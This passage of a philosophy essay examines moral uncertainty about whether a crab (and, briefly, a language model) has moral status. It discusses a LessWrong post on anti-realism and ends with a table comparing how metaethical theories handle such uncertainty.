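A cook who merely suspects that error theory is true gets a different result. If she gives it a 0.1 chance and is 80 per cent confident of the principle if error theory is false, the chance that the principle is true is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the product is 0.216. Boiling the crab still has a far higher expected loss than stunning it.

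Other anti-realists still ask about status, but treat it as a question about themselves. For example, *Against asking if AIs are conscious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people developed the concept of consciousness to understand one another, and that the question of whether it applies to a language model may have no good answer. Similarly, people with legs but no arms might have one word that could mean either "leg" or "limb". When they first met someone with arms, they might wonder whether the word applied to arms, but nothing in their past use of it would settle this.

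The author similarly argues that because moral realism is false, there is no "ground truth" about whether a given mind is a moral patient. If you had a settled opinion on every purely moral question, there would still be a kind of fact about this, since a mind would be a moral patient if you would consider it morally relevant once you knew everything about it. But nobody has such complete opinions. Learning about an alien mind might give you new concepts and new moral opinions, and these would not be discoveries of anything that was already true.

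Commenters objected that the post dismissed realism too quickly. One argued that even if evolution explains human moral judgement, that is no evidence for or against moral facts. Another replied that such an explanation removes the motivation for believing in them. The author added that if common moral intuitions did match an objective truth, something must have caused the match, which again raises the realist's problem of explaining moral knowledge.

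Another dispute concerned the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, which some commenters read as tying moral truth to what humans would want after extended reflection. Some called this realism because it makes moral claims true or false and lets people be mistaken, while others called it subjectivism because nothing beyond human values makes the claims true. The disagreement was partly about the word "realism", since such a theory counts as minimal but not robust realism. The post's author conceded that the theory would give a definite answer about whether an AI is a moral patient, but doubted that a person's reflection would lead to the same coherent view whatever route it took.

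That doubt is the best point in the discussion, and it applies to Lenman's improved self and to any constructivist who relies on ideal reflection. A cook who studied crab nerves and then worked in a restaurant might end up with different values from one who did the reverse. If eight out of ten routes of reflection ended in concern for crabs, a cook could call the moral chance 0.8. But that figure would not be the probability of some hidden fact about what she "really" values, and more thought might never bring it to 0 or 1.

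The doubt is weaker for crabs than for language models. Most people already think pain matters, and would still think so after most ways of reflecting further. For them, whether a crab is a moral patient depends mostly on whether it feels pain, which is a good question even if moral realism is false. The post's conclusion is most plausible for minds so strange that we don't yet know which of their features to ask about.

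### Who can hold the strong view

A realist can hold the strong evidence-relative view, on which the crab has a status of 0.3 for the cook, as long as she takes the evidence principle to be stance-independent. She might also be undecided between that principle and sentientism, but the crab's expected status is 0.3 however she divides her confidence between them. This is because the crab certainly has a status of 0.3 under the evidence principle, and has a 0.3 chance of a status of 1 under sentientism.

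Expressivists can hold the strong view too. On Berker's account, "the crab has some status because there is a 0.3 chance that it feels pain" expresses limited concern for the crab, based on a belief about the evidence. A person can consistently have such a concern, though most people's concern for animals seems to rest on beliefs about the animals themselves.

The strong view is harder to reconcile with theories that appeal to the responses of fully informed people. Someone who knew everything about the crab would know whether it felt pain, so the 0.3 would play no part in her direct response to it. If the crab felt nothing, and only pain moved her, she wouldn't care about it at all. That conflicts with the strong view, so an anti-realist can't combine that view with the simplest form of the LessWrong author's formula for moral patienthood. Constructivists and response-dependent theorists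 can avoid the conflict by asking which principle informed people would endorse, rather than how they would respond to the crab. Those people could know that this crab feels nothing and still endorse a principle that gives it a status of 0.3 for a cook who doesn't know. Only the error theorist has to reject the strong view outright, because it implies that some crabs have moral status.

| View | What the moral uncertainty is about | Could everyone with the best evidence be wrong? | What new evidence about crabs normally changes | Can it include the strong view? |
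|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust realism | Whether a stance-independent principle is true | Yes | Our estimate of the crab's status | Yes |
| Response-dependent realism | How suitable people would respond | No, if they are suitable people | Our estimate of their response | Yes, if they respond to the principle and not directly to the crab |
| Constructivism | What a standpoint or procedure yields, if anything | No, if they reason as the theory requires | Our estimate of what the resulting principles imply | Yes, if agents would endorse the evidence principle |
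| Expressivism | No special fact; it is a partial or divided commitment | Yes for other people; disputed for one's own deepest values | The beliefs on which our concern rests | Yes, if concern rests on beliefs about the evidence |
| Error theory | Nothing, except whether error theory is true | Yes, if they believe that anything has moral status | Only our beliefs about crabs | No |
| Anti-realism based on reflection | What one would care about on reflection | No, if reflection gives one answer; otherwise there may be no fact | Our estimate of what we would care about, and sometimes our values | Only if reflection tests the principle and not the crab |
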